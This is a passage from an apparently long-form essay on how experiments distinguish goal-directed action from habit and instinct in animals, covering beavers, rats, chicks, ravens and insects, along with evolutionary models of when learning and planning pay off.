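Wilsson put young beavers in running water, and they built nearly perfect dams on their first attempt. In still or very slow water they didn't build. But when he played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker, they built over the speaker, even on dry concrete, according to Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build*. In another test, Wilsson let water escape silently through a clear pipe and played the sound somewhere else. Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver* reports that the beavers covered the speaker and didn't plug the leak, although they could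 see it.

These are popular accounts of Wilsson's work, but zoologists have also taken sound seriously. According to Żurowski's *Building activity of beavers* (1992), the French zoologist P. B. Richard concluded in 1983 that an inborn mechanism makes beavers build and that sounds help to start and steer the work. Żurowski himself doubted that sound was so important. He had watched beavers reintroduced to two Polish lake districts, and counted 27 dams at 17 sites. A person could hear flowing water at only one of these sites before the beavers built there. The river Krutynia, which was more than a metre deep and had plenty of willow on its banks, had many noisy places, but he never saw a dam there.

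Żurowski thought the beavers built dams mainly for safety, because they flee into water when in danger. At five sites dams also seemed to give them safe access to new supplies of winter food. On one brook, two groups of beavers had eaten most of the food around their ponds, and each built another dam a few dozen metres downstream. When spring floods washed one of these dams away, the beavers rebuilt it three times, twice in a different place. They cut trees beside the new pond and took the branches upstream to their winter store.

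This looks much more like building for a purpose than piling mud on a loudspeaker does. But Żurowski's observations are weaker evidence about what guides the beavers, because safety could be the function of their dams without being a goal they pursue, and beavers may hear water that people cannot. He suggested that beavers might use the sound to detect damage to an existing dam. If so, sound could matter for repairs even if it has little influence on where beavers build a new dam.

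Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, tried to separate the cues with one young beaver. The beaver went to great lengths to avoid flowing water but did not respond systematically to changes in water level. When Hartman separated the flow from its sound, the beaver avoided changes in sound, especially the sound of flowing water. Żurowski says that it fled from the recorded sound to a safer den and never started building. Wilsson's beavers behaved very differently, and we can't tell from a single captive animal which response is typical. Martinez Beavers' *Beavers go to Harvard* reports that a graduate student found relatively little research on how beavers build dams.

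### A sealed dam or silence?

At least three explanations fit the results of Wilsson's loudspeaker experiments. The sound might simply trigger piling, the beaver might be trying to stop the sound, or it might take the sound as evidence of a leak that it wants to seal. We can't tell which is right from a beaver covering a speaker once.

To find out, an experimenter would have to control the sound, the leak and the water level separately, and then change what happens after the beaver has done some work:

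- If the sound is only a trigger, the beaver should keep piling for as long as the speaker plays, and should not try a different method when piling has no effect.
- If the goal is silence, the beaver should stop when the speaker goes quiet even though the pond is still draining. If mud does not muffle the speaker, it should try something else, such as moving the speaker.
- If the goal is a sealed dam, the beaver should learn to ignore a speaker that never signals a loss of water, and should look for a silent leak when the pond begins to fall.

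Wilsson's silent pipe counts against the idea that beavers aim for a sealed dam, at least for the beavers he tested. But they may not have had enough time to learn that the speaker's sound didn't come from a leak, or to feel the effects of a falling water level. A fair test would give many beavers several weeks, and would include wild adults that had already maintained a dam through a winter. Even if beavers only aim to stop the noise, they would usually seal the dam too, because in a natural stream the noise normally comes from escaping water.

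### Rigid at one step, flexible at another

Fabre, in *The Ignorance of Instinct*, wrote that nothing is difficult for instinct within an animal's usual way of life and nothing is easy outside it. He overstated the contrast, but he was right that an animal's skill at one task is a poor guide to how it will cope with another. A single sequence of behaviour can also have both fixed and flexible parts. *Induced parental care in a poison frog* reports that tadpoles on an adult frog's back set off a stereotyped series of actions, in which the frog heads quickly for a pool, inspects it, leaves the tadpoles there and goes home. The order is fixed, but the frog depends on long-term memory to find its way. The study compares the frog's behaviour with the parental behaviour of digger wasps.

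The response to one blocked step is therefore not enough to classify a whole species as rigid or flexible. Baerends's wasps could repeat a pointless check twenty times and still adjust a day's deliveries after a single inspection. Fabre's test alone would make digger wasps seem much more like the thermostat than they are.

The evolutionary argument is more plausible when applied to each step of a behaviour separately. The position of a nest, the growth of a larva and the size of a caterpillar are different every time, so a wasp benefits from adjusting to them. Prey left at the entrance on flat ground probably moves much less often, so there would be little selection for a better response when it does. However, this explanation is easy to invent after the fact, because one can always say that an animal is rigid where its ancestors didn't need to be flexible.

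Teschner's slopes suggest a test. If frequent slipping favours flexibility, wasps from steep sandy banks should abandon the repeated check sooner than wasps of the same species from level ground. Raising both groups on level ground would help show whether any difference was inherited or whether the wasps on the slopes had just had more practice.

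## How can an experiment show that an animal acts for the sake of an outcome?

Wilsson's beavers covered a loudspeaker with mud, but it is hard to tell from this whether they wanted silence, a sealed dam or nothing at all. Psychologists face the same difficulty with a rat that presses a lever and gets food. The rat may press because it expects a pellet. Or earlier pellets may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat now presses when it sees the lever, without expecting anything. Psychologists call the second kind of response a *habit*. A situation triggers it, regardless of what the result is currently worth to the animal.

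While the lever works and the rat is hungry, the two look the same. In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that it depends on two things:

- *What the animal has learned about the result.* If the action stops making a difference to whether the outcome happens, the animal should act less. Dickinson later called this the instrumental criterion.
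- *What the result is worth now.* If the outcome loses its value, the animal should act less. This is the goal criterion.

Psychologists call an action goal-directed when it meets both criteria, a narrower use of the term than Nagel's. Okasha points out that an insect flying towards a light would count as goal-directed for Nagel and Mayr, but in the psychologists' debate it is a standard example of an instinct.

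Heyes and Dickinson (1995) argue in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that watching animals in the wild cannot replace these experiments. Natural selection fits behaviour to the conditions in which a species lives, so an animal will appear to act sensibly there even if it has no beliefs or desires. The experimenter therefore has to create a situation in which an action no longer has its usual consequences.

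### Spoiling the reward

In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, the experimenter makes a reward unattractive and then tests whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this twice with hungry rats:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind of food that did not depend on pressing. In the first experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the second they alternated within each session.
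2. The experimenters gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods. The usual method is to follow the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. One group acquired an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group to the free food.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but pressing produced nothing.

In both experiments, the rats that had come to dislike the food they got from the lever pressed less than the control group. General sickness or a dislike of the test chamber cannot explain the difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion. Adams and Dickinson later let the rats work for food again and confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

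In the last step pressing produces nothing, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to a disgusting pellet. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat acting from habit would get one that now disgusted it and learn to press less. After a few presses it would look just like a rat acting for the sake of the pellet. In the actual test the rat has never pressed the lever and received a disgusting pellet, so it can press less than the control group only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are disgusting.

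Studies of brain damage also provide evidence that it matters whether the test includes rewards. In *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000), rats with damage to a region of the cortex that deals with taste still learned normally to press a lever and pull a chain. Eating their fill of one food then affected which action they performed less than usual, but only in a test without rewards. Apparently, that test requires a memory that rats can do without when the test includes rewards.

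The same method also works when the outcome is made more attractive instead of less. In one experiment, thirsty rats made several responses that produced differently flavoured drinks. Experimenters later paired one flavour with sugar. The rats then became more likely to perform the response that had produced that flavour, although they had never performed it for a drink they liked that much.

Devaluation can also make an animal look less goal-directed than it is. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that had learned to work for a sugar solution while hungry. Switching them from hunger to thirst changed how they worked only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. The rats seem to have needed that experience to learn how much the solution was worth to them when thirsty. An experimenter who didn't provide it would have wrongly concluded that they were not working for the solution.

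### Giving the food away

Passing a devaluation test shows that an animal's behaviour depends on an expected food, but not always that the animal has learned that its own action produces the food. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, a lever signalled food, and some rats tended to go to the food cup and others to the lever. After a little training, devaluing the food reduced responses only in the rats that favoured the cup. These rats passed the test even though the food had arrived whatever they did.

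To test the instrumental criterion, psychologists use *contingency degradation*, in which the reward starts to arrive whether or not the animal acts. The pellets are as good as before, and a press is still sometimes followed by one, but pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely. The usual measure of this is the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a rat gets food on 5 per cent of its lever presses and never gets food without pressing. Then ΔP, the probability of food with a press minus the probability without one, is 0.05. If the experimenter also delivers food equally often when the rat does not press, ΔP falls to zero. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of research on goal-directed behaviour, explains that animals typically respond less after this change. A pure habit should last longer, because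 food still follows pressing as often as before.

The free food might also make the rat less hungry, or keep it busy eating. Experimenters therefore teach an animal two actions that earn different rewards, then give away only one of the rewards. If the animal cuts back mainly on the action that used to earn the free reward, a general loss of appetite is not the reason. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* reports tests of both criteria in the same animals. The rats learned two actions and chose between them after one reward had lost its value. They then trained again and chose once more after selective degradation, in which the experimenters gave away only one reward. Neither choice test included rewards.

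Okasha accepts the goal criterion but thinks the instrumental one is too strict, because an animal might act from something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn which of its actions cause which rewards. He would call behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. He admits that this standard is vaguer. It also depends on how inventive critics are, since one of them may later find a simple explanation. But he is right that an animal can fail a contingency test and still have goals. If the test was fair, such an animal lacks learned knowledge of what its action does.

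### How much practice makes a habit?

In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that rats with much more practice kept pressing for a devalued food. This became the standard account of how habits form, in which an animal first acts for the outcome and repetition gradually makes the action automatic. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a 2011 modelling paper, refers to a long series of replications.

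More recent results are much less consistent. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats had two, eight or 16 sessions of training, and only those with 16 pressed less after devaluation. Another group, trained for longer, did not show the effect. The loss of sensitivity after long training agrees with Adams, but the standard account does not explain why rats were insensitive after two or eight sessions. Their early presses may not have been for the sake of the food.

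Some animals never seem to form the habit. The 44 rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) pressed a lever for alcohol, and even after at least 100 sessions they pressed less when they had just drunk their fill. The rats varied, and some became more sensitive to devaluation with practice. The schedule of rewards may matter. These rats earned a drink for every few presses, so each press brought the next drink closer. In many experiments that do find habits, a reward becomes available only after an unpredictable wait, and pressing faster earns the animal little.

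Results in mice tend to support the standard account. Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, found that extensive practice made an action habitual, so that mice no longer adjusted it when its reward lost value. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* (September 2026) reports that, after long training and devaluation, pressing did not fall significantly in 20 ordinary mice but did fall in 15 BTBR mice. This is weak evidence of habit in the ordinary mice, because a test with 20 animals can easily miss a moderate fall.

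Habits have been hardest to produce in human volunteers. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to create them in the laboratory. One attempt repeated the only earlier experiment in which extra practice had produced habits in healthy people. In the original, volunteers pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos over either one day or three. The experimenters then let them eat their fill of one snack to make it unappealing, and tested them without reward.

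Contingency tests have been no better at detecting habits. In the three preregistered experiments of *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), people practised for three days before the experimenters changed the rule so that pressing a key made a reward less likely. They reduced their key pressing as much as people who had practised less.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that people who appear to respond out of habit may keep responding because the experimenters failed to make the outcome unattractive enough. For example, someone who presses a key because they still want a few more crisps is acting for the sake of the crisps, not out of habit.

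Animals do form habits, but the number of repetitions poorly predicts when. A rat that fails a devaluation test might have passed it a few weeks earlier, so one test of well-practised animals can't show that their species is incapable of acting for an outcome.

### Chicks that had to walk away from food

Walking towards food seems a more natural case of acting for the sake of an outcome than pressing a lever, which rats must be trained to do. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested this case with 40 hungry chicks, which were a few days old at the start. Each chick stood in a straight alley with a familiar food cup. Photocells tracked the chick's position, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick.

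For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. A chick that took a step of 5 centimetres towards the cup drove it 10 centimetres further on, so the gap grew by 5 centimetres. If the chick walked away instead, the cup followed at twice the speed and caught up. For the other half, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could reach it in the usual way by walking a little further. Hershberger also varied whether the cup moved alone or the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with it, which gave four groups of 10. Each chick had 100 trials over 10 days, with up to a minute to reach the cup. These are the percentages of successful trials:

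| What moved | Twice as far as the chick | Half as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| The cup and all the visible surroundings | 22% | 94% |
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |

The unsuccessful chicks weren't slow or uninterested. Some ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched the motor off at the end, all four groups reached the food on at least 96 per cent of trials.

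Chicks in the 35 per cent group did fairly well at first, then got worse. A piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the point where chick and cup would meet, and the chicks learned to run to the tape, turn round and eat. With practice they began to turn too early, and chased the cup away again. Some would walk slowly away from the cup, pecking at the wall, then turn suddenly and lunge at the cup.

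One chick in the hardest group, No. 3, found a way to cope and failed on only six of its last 60 trials. It walked sideways with its head held high, apparently ignoring the cup, and stopped when the tape was directly in front of it. If it put its head down too soon or too late, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did, but soon gave up.

These failures weaken the claim that ordinary approach is goal-directed in the psychologists' sense. If a chick walks towards food because it has learned that doing so brings the food closer, a hundred trials in which the food moves farther away instead should teach it to walk the other way. Most of Hershberger's chicks did not learn this. The sight of food seems to have drawn them towards it whether or not walking towards it brought it closer.

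An earlier experiment supports this reading. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from hatching, so the birds had no chance to learn that approaching food or water led to eating or drinking. The chicks still approached a lit key that signalled food or water and made feeding or drinking movements at it. They did not do this when the key signalled sand.

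Hershberger drew a different conclusion. He was testing William Powers's theory that organisms act to make what they perceive match what they intend to perceive. On this view, the chick does intend to reach the cup, and its legs automatically reduce the gap it sees. When Hershberger reversed the effect of walking, the same automatic correction widened the gap, as it would in a torpedo with its steering wired backwards. This account is compatible with Heyes and Dickinson's conclusion, because a chick may steer towards food by feedback, which is enough for wantlike behaviour, without having learned what its steps do.

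The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks did get food on roughly 30 per cent of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. In reply, Heyes and Dickinson described a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and pecked at it. When the rule changed so that any peck cancelled the food, the pigeon kept pecking and got nothing, until the signal no longer seemed to mean food and the pecking died away. The food then returned, and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had believed that pecking brought food, the trials without pecks should have corrected the belief, but the food on those trials started it pecking again.

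This is a good answer to the objection, but we shouldn't conclude too much from the chicks. They were very young and had lived in small cages that were dark except for five minutes in every hour, so they had little experience of what walking does. Their ancestors had also never met food that moved away at twice their speed. An animal that fails under such strange conditions could still learn the consequences of its actions under more ordinary ones.

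An animal may also reach an outcome without acting for the sake of it. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) pointed out that a chick may get round a barrier just by moving about at random after failing to go through it. Once outside, it could follow the sounds and smells of its cagemates. They suggested watching where a chick goes when it can no longer see its goal. James's frog might likewise escape from under the jar by restless swimming.

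### Fish, crickets and bees

According to Osvath and Johansson (2024), in *A short natural history of mental time travels*, bony fish can use a mental map of their surroundings to reach a goal from any starting position, and damage to the part of the brain that corresponds to our hippocampus badly impairs this ability. These findings are good evidence of plasticity and a simple world-model, but they don't show whether the fish would stop heading for a reward that had lost its value.

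*Food or friends* comes closer to testing that. Zebrafish learned to tell two visual signals apart for either food or the sight of other fish. When the experimenters swapped the rewards, the fish that had been working for food responded less vigorously, though just as accurately. The experimenters concluded that zebrafish represent goals, but the fish had already experienced the new reward when they slowed down. They could therefore have been learning directly from a weaker reward, a possibility that Adams and Dickinson's unrewarded test rules out. In another swimming task, zebrafish did not react to losing part of a reward, and the experimenters suggested that too much training might have made the fish's behaviour habitual.

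Crickets have passed part of a better test. Experimenters taught field crickets that an odour meant water, then let them drink until they were no longer thirsty. After a normal amount of training, the crickets stopped responding to the odour, but after much more training they kept responding, as Adams's rats had kept pressing. So a reward's current value can affect an insect's behaviour. But the water did not depend on anything the crickets did, so these experiments could not test the instrumental criterion.

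Honeybees stick out their tongues when they expect sugar. In *Devaluation of sucrose 1 M*, a data set on 319 bees, experimenters taught the bees to respond this way to an odour that signalled sugar, then tried to put them off sugar by pairing it with bitter quinine, lithium chloride or amygdalin, a plant toxin. None of these made the bees less responsive to sugar. Because the sugar had not lost its value, the experiment can't show whether the bees' response to the odour depended on that value.

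The evidence that animals meet both criteria is therefore strongest in rats. There is some evidence that the value or location of an outcome affects what insects and fish do, but much less that they have learned what their own actions do. The tests may explain part of this gap, since psychologists have spent decades adapting levers, foods and poisons to rats.

### Ravens that save a tool

An animal could meet both criteria without planning as the driver with the street map does. Some of the best evidence of planning comes from rats. In the 1930s the American psychologist Edward Tolman noticed that rats often pause where a maze forks and look one way, then the other. Later researchers recorded from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular place. Osvath and Johansson report that during these pauses, the cells' activity represents different routes ahead.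 This looks much like considering the options, but a recording alone can't prove that the activity determines which way the rat turns.

Osvath and Johansson think that birds and mammals separately evolved a capacity to simulate options before choosing, and that they benefited from it because warm-blooded animals need so much food. They add that it is uncertain whether any reptiles have precursors of this capacity, and that very few studies have compared animal groups.

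In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath published an experiment that tested whether ravens plan. The ravens first learned to open a box of food with a particular tool. Later, with the box out of sight, they could take one object from a tray. They usually took the tool, kept it and used it when the box came back, which in some trials was the next day. They did much the same with a token they could exchange for food. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens' planning is not limited to activities, such as hiding food, for which they might have a special instinct.

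The main rival explanation is *associative learning*, in which experience strengthens links between cues, actions and rewards, and the animal predicts nothing. A cue that regularly comes before food gradually gains value, and whatever comes before that cue can then gain value too. Suppose food is worth 10 points, and each experience moves a cue's value a tenth of the way towards the value of what followed it. The open box is worth 1 point after one success and 1.9 after two, and the tool that opens it soon starts to gain value as well. By the end of training, the raven may pick the tool from the tray because it has become more attractive than the other objects, without thinking about tomorrow.

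Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues raised this objection soon after the raven experiment came out. In 2018 the Swedish researcher Johan Lind tested the idea by simulating animals that learned only in this associative way. In versions of the experiments on ravens and great apes, the simulated animals came to choose the useful object much as the real animals had. This shows that the choices don't require planning, though the ravens may still have been planning. Osvath has not been persuaded by the objection, and in 2024 he and Johansson still cited the research on crows and apes as a reason to doubt that only humans can mentally travel into the future.

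Researchers also disagree about how to explain other clever behaviour. Western scrub jays delay hiding food, or choose concealed places for it, if other birds are watching. Nicola Clayton, Nathan Emery and Dickinson have argued that only beliefs, desires and memories can explain this. Okasha, however, concludes that the jumping spider *Portia* does no planning. He cites the psychologist Louise Barrett's explanation that the spider finds its detours by a rule of thumb, moving according to whether it sees horizontal lines. This rule may well explain how the spider traces a route with its eyes, but it is less clear how it would explain the choice of a walkway after the prey is out of sight.

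A better test of the ravens would combine a delay with devaluation. A raven would first learn that one tool opens a box of meat and another opens a box of cheese, with equal practice at both. The experimenter would then let it eat as much meat as it likes and offer it both tools while the boxes are away. Lind's kind of associative learner should take either tool about equally often, because both have the same history of success. A raven that takes the cheese tool must be using what it knows about which food each tool gets. To find out whether the raven is thinking ahead, the experimenter could make sure it will be hungry for meat again before the boxes return, and see whether it takes the meat tool while it is still full.

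## When does a general strategy leave more offspring than a fixed routine?

Ravens may plan for tomorrow, but planning takes time and brain tissue, so natural selection favours it only where animals that plan leave more offspring than those that don't. The same is true of learning and any other ability that gets an animal past an obstacle. Whether selection favours such an ability depends largely on how often obstacles occur. It also matters whether they strike a few animals at a time or a whole generation at once, as an example with invented numbers shows.

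### A break-even point

Suppose an animal must reach food before it can breed. Animals with a fixed routine succeed 90 per cent of the time when the way is clear, but only 10 per cent when it is blocked. Animals with a general strategy succeed 70 per cent of the time in both cases. The 70 per cent already accounts for the strategy's disadvantages, such as a brain that uses more energy and time spent exploring. The probability that the way is blocked is p.

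First, let blockages strike individuals independently, as fallen trees might close some paths and leave others open. In a large population, roughly the same share of animals will then meet a blockage in every generation, and we can simply compare average success:

- Fixed routine: 0.9 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p = 0.9 − 0.8p
- General strategy: 0.7

These are equal when 0.8p = 0.2, so the general strategy wins if blockages occur more than 25 per cent of the time.

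Now let a blockage strike every animal in a generation, as a drought might. Each generation's success multiplies the size of the lineage, so one very bad generation can undo the growth of several good ones. Long-run growth therefore follows the geometric mean, which for n generations is the nth root of the n success rates multiplied together. If blockages strike a fraction p of generations, the two strategies grow equally fast when:

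0.9^(1 − p) × 0.1^p = 0.7

Taking logarithms gives p = ln(0.9 ÷ 0.7) ÷ ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 0.251 ÷ 2.197, or about 0.114. The general strategy now leaves more offspring over many generations if blockages occur in more than about 11 per cent of them.

Between 11 and 25 per cent, the winner depends on how the blockages fall. Suppose they occur 20 per cent of the time, each successful animal leaves two offspring, and 1,000 animals of each kind start out with plenty of room. These are their approximate numbers after ten generations:

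| How blockages fall | Fixed routine | General strategy |
|---|---|---|
| On individuals, independently | 50,400 | 28,900 |
| On everyone, in two of the ten generations | 4,400 | 28,900 |

The fixed routine has higher average success than the general strategy in both rows, 74 per cent against 70. In the second row, though, each of the two bad generations cuts the routine's numbers by four-fifths.

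The same arithmetic applies to the premise that even a little flexibility is an advantage. Imagine an animal that mostly follows the routine but sometimes tries something else when it fails. Its success rises from 10 to 15 per cent when the way is blocked, but wasted effort lowers it from 90 to 89 per cent when the way is clear. If blockages strike individuals independently, this animal does better than one with the pure routine once the way is blocked more than about 17 per cent of the time, a much lower threshold than for the full general strategy. If the wasted effort lowered success by three percentage points instead of one, the threshold would be 37.5 per cent. A little flexibility can therefore become an advantage at a lower or higher rate of blockage than a lot of flexibility, depending on how much the wasted effort reduces success.

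The example also assumes that an animal's success doesn't depend on what the others do. But if half the population learns to reach the same food by a side route, there is less food for each of them. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* criticises an influential early analysis for a similar simplification, treating competitors' behaviour as a fixed part of the surroundings even though the competitors were also learning.

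### Change between generations, regularity within a lifetime

The behavioural ecologist David Stephens showed in 1991 that environmental change affects the evolution of learning differently depending on whether it happens between generations or within an animal's lifetime. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises his conclusion that learning is an advantage when events change from one generation to the next but are regular within a generation.

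Suppose some birds live for ten days and each day eat either a red berry or a blue one, only one of which is nourishing. Some inherit a fixed preference. Others choose at random on the first day, then stay with that colour if it fed them and switch for good if it didn't. If the nourishing colour never changes, birds that inherit the right preference eat well on all ten days. The learners average 9.5 days because half of them pick the wrong colour on the first day, so they do worse even if the ability to learn has no other drawback.

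Now suppose the nourishing colour sometimes changes between generations but stays the same throughout each bird's life. The learners still average 9.5 days. If an inherited preference is right only half the time, the birds that rely on it average five days. Learners do better as long as an inherited preference is right less than 95 per cent of the time.

Finally, suppose the colour changes at random every day. The first day's berry can't be used to predict the second day's, so both kinds of bird average five good days. Learning now brings no benefit to make up for any time or energy it takes, even though this environment changes more than the others. Inherited answers go out of date when the environment changes between generations, but an animal can replace them only if what it learns stays true long enough to use.

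Lifespan matters for the same reason. If the birds lived only two days, the learners would average 1.5 good days, and an inherited preference that was right more than 75 per cent of the time would do better. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* reports a similar effect in simulated foragers, which could learn efficiently within about 20 time steps. Learning evolved less readily when they lived for 50 steps than when they lived for 500. The difference was greatest where the environment changed slowly or only slightly, because natural selection could then keep inherited behaviour roughly up to date. When learning did evolve in the short-lived foragers, they spent fewer steps on it but a larger share of their lives.

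Some ways of life are also easier to learn than others. As *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* points out, hunting is typically less predictable for a carnivore than foraging is for a herbivore, so the carnivore needs more experience to learn what works. This makes it hard to apply Stephens's model to a real species. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change decide when learning evolves. But they add that the definition of change varies between models, and that comparing living species requires assumptions about their past that often can't be checked.

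### Too many situations to inherit

Stephens's model, like most such models, compares learners with animals that can inherit only one response. Even without learning, real animals can do better by switching between several inherited routines, as the reed warbler might.

Dridi and Lehmann (2015) compared learning with this stronger competitor in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*. In their model, an animal has a fixed number of memory slots, each of which can hold the response to one situation. Some slots hold inherited responses, which are always correct. The rest start empty and fill with learned responses, which are better than guessing but may be worse than the inherited ones. When the learned slots are full, the animal forgets any situation it hasn't met recently and has to relearn the response if that situation returns.

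Suppose all the animals in a population have m slots and fill every one with an inherited response. A mutant that gives up one of these responses and uses the slot for learning will spread if:

P × (N − m + 1) × (L − U) > C − U

N is the number of different situations in the environment, and C, L and U are the payoffs of a correct inherited response, a learned response and a guess. With only one slot for learning, the mutant can remember only the last new situation it met, so P is the probability of meeting the same situation twice in a row. The left side is what the mutant gains from learning, and the right side is what it loses by giving up one perfect response.

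In some of their calculations, Dridi and Lehmann use 20 slots and payoffs of 10, 5.5 and 1. Suppose such an animal meets situations from a set of ten at a time, and a new set replaces the old one after 12 encounters on average. The mutant then spreads if the environment contains at least 41 situations. With only 21, it would lose far more than it gained. In this model, learning can evolve even when the environment is the same for parents and offspring, because it contains too many situations for an animal to inherit a response to each.

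Learning still needs some regularity. Inherited responses do better if the set of situations changes too quickly, or is so large that the animal usually forgets a situation before meeting it again. But when learning works almost as well as inheritance, the animal that does best in much of the model inherits no responses. Such animals probably don't exist, and Dridi and Lehmann infer that something prevents real learning from becoming that efficient.

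The result depends on inherited and learned responses competing for the same limited store. That seems a fair way to represent limited resources, but nobody can directly count how many responses a real animal can store. Dridi and Lehmann suggest testing the model indirectly. If it is right, species that range widely, perceive fine detail and live a long time should meet more distinct situations and therefore be better at learning.

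### Prey that plan their escape

An animal can learn without planning, as a rat does when it acquires a habit. Mugan and MacIver studied when planning is worthwhile in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (2020). They simulated a prey animal trying to reach safety on a grid of 15 by 15 squares before a predator caught it. The predator was on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved roughly at random.

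The prey had one of two controllers, that is, one of two ways of choosing its moves:

- The *planning* prey imagined possible sequences of its own moves and the predator's replies, and chose a move that tended to turn out well. It then planned again after every move. Depending on the trial, it could simulate 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 future states. If it couldn't see the predator, it worked with a set of guesses about where the predator might be.
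- The *habit* prey had a library of complete routes that had previously led a planning prey to safety. It picked one, with a preference for routes that had served it well, and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did.

The first set of simulations represented open water, with no obstacles on the grid and prey that could see only one to five squares ahead. Prey that planned survived significantly more often when they could see further if they simulated 1,000 or 5,000 future states, but not if they simulated only 100. The best planners did not do significantly better than the habit prey at any range of vision. Nearly all the successful routes ran along the edges of the grid, so prey could simply repeat one.

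The second set represented land. Mugan and MacIver scattered obstacles over the grid at ten levels of clutter, with 20 different layouts at each level, and the prey could see as far as the obstacles allowed. They measured clutter by entropy, which is zero on an empty grid and rises towards one as obstacles cover up to half of it. Planning beat habit only at entropies between 0.4 and 0.6, when obstacles covered roughly 8 to 15 per cent of the squares. With less or more clutter, the two did not differ significantly.

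In the emptier and the more crowded grids, the prey again had a few standard routes that usually worked. In moderately cluttered grids, the best move depended on where the predator was and what it could see, so a stored route that had worked against one approach could lead straight into the predator on another. Planning prey used obstacles to block the predator's view, sometimes moving back and forth behind one until the predator had gone the wrong way.

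Planning prey needed to see far ahead to gain this advantage. When Mugan and MacIver limited their sight to one, three or five squares in such grids, they no longer did significantly better than habit prey with unrestricted sight. The short-sighted planners often made fatal mistakes because they based their plans on a wrong belief about where the predator was.

Prey also did not need to plan all the time. A third, hybrid controller followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and started planning as it moved into well-connected parts, where prey and predator both had more routes. Survival did not differ significantly between prey with this controller and prey that planned at every step. Similarly, in the blocked-path example, an animal could use the routine when the path is clear and the general strategy when it is blocked. If it could switch reliably and without any added disadvantage,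 it would do at least as well as an animal that always used one or the other, however often the path was blocked.

### From a grid to the evolution of planning

Mugan and MacIver suggest that the move from water to land helped planning to evolve. Animals can see about a hundred times further in air than in water, so those on land have more time to decide. They compared the gaps in their grids with those in natural habitats and found that planning helped most in patchy landscapes like savannas, where open and closed areas lie side by side. They found no significant advantage in grids resembling coral reefs or flat seabeds with patches of seagrass.

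The simulations are only indirect evidence for this history, because the prey did not reproduce and planning could not spread through a population of habit prey. Mugan and MacIver measured how often each kind of prey survived, without accounting for the resources a brain needs to plan. They also gave the prey a complete map of the grid and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. A real animal would have to learn both, and might die while doing so.

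The omitted effort of planning could be large. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4,096 sequences of six moves and more than 268 million sequences of 14, the fewest moves that could take the prey to safety. Even with 5,000 simulated states, the prey could look only about six moves ahead. Following a stored route takes the same small effort at every step, however long the route is.

The comparison with habit is also narrow. A rat can switch habits when the situation changes, but the simulated prey that relied on habit committed to a whole route at the start. Mugan and MacIver didn't test prey that followed simple rules, such as moving behind the nearest obstacle whenever the predator comes into view. Such prey might have done nearly as well as the planners with much less computation. The simulations therefore show that reacting to the predator matters in moderately cluttered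 environments, but not that an animal has to plan to react well.

Seeing far on land can't be enough by itself for planning to evolve, either. Osvath and Johansson accept that land gave animals more reason to plan, but doubt that the first land vertebrates did so. Today's amphibians still have the specialised neurons that trigger a fish's very fast escape, and their brains have few additional adaptations for navigation. The energy that neurons use may explain part of the delay. Species with relatively larger brains tend to live longer among warm-blooded animals, but shorter lives among reptiles. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the benefits of extra brain tissue may outweigh its energy use in a mouse but not in a lizard, even if both live among the same bushes.

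### A task where planning earns almost nothing

Planning can bring no more reward than habit, even when it is accurate and needs no extra brain. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found this in a task that psychologists had used for years to tell planning from habit in people. The player first chooses between what are, in effect, two doors. Each door leads to its usual room 70 per cent of the time and to the other door's usual room 30 per cent of the time. In each room the player chooses between two more options, each with a probability of reward that drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent.

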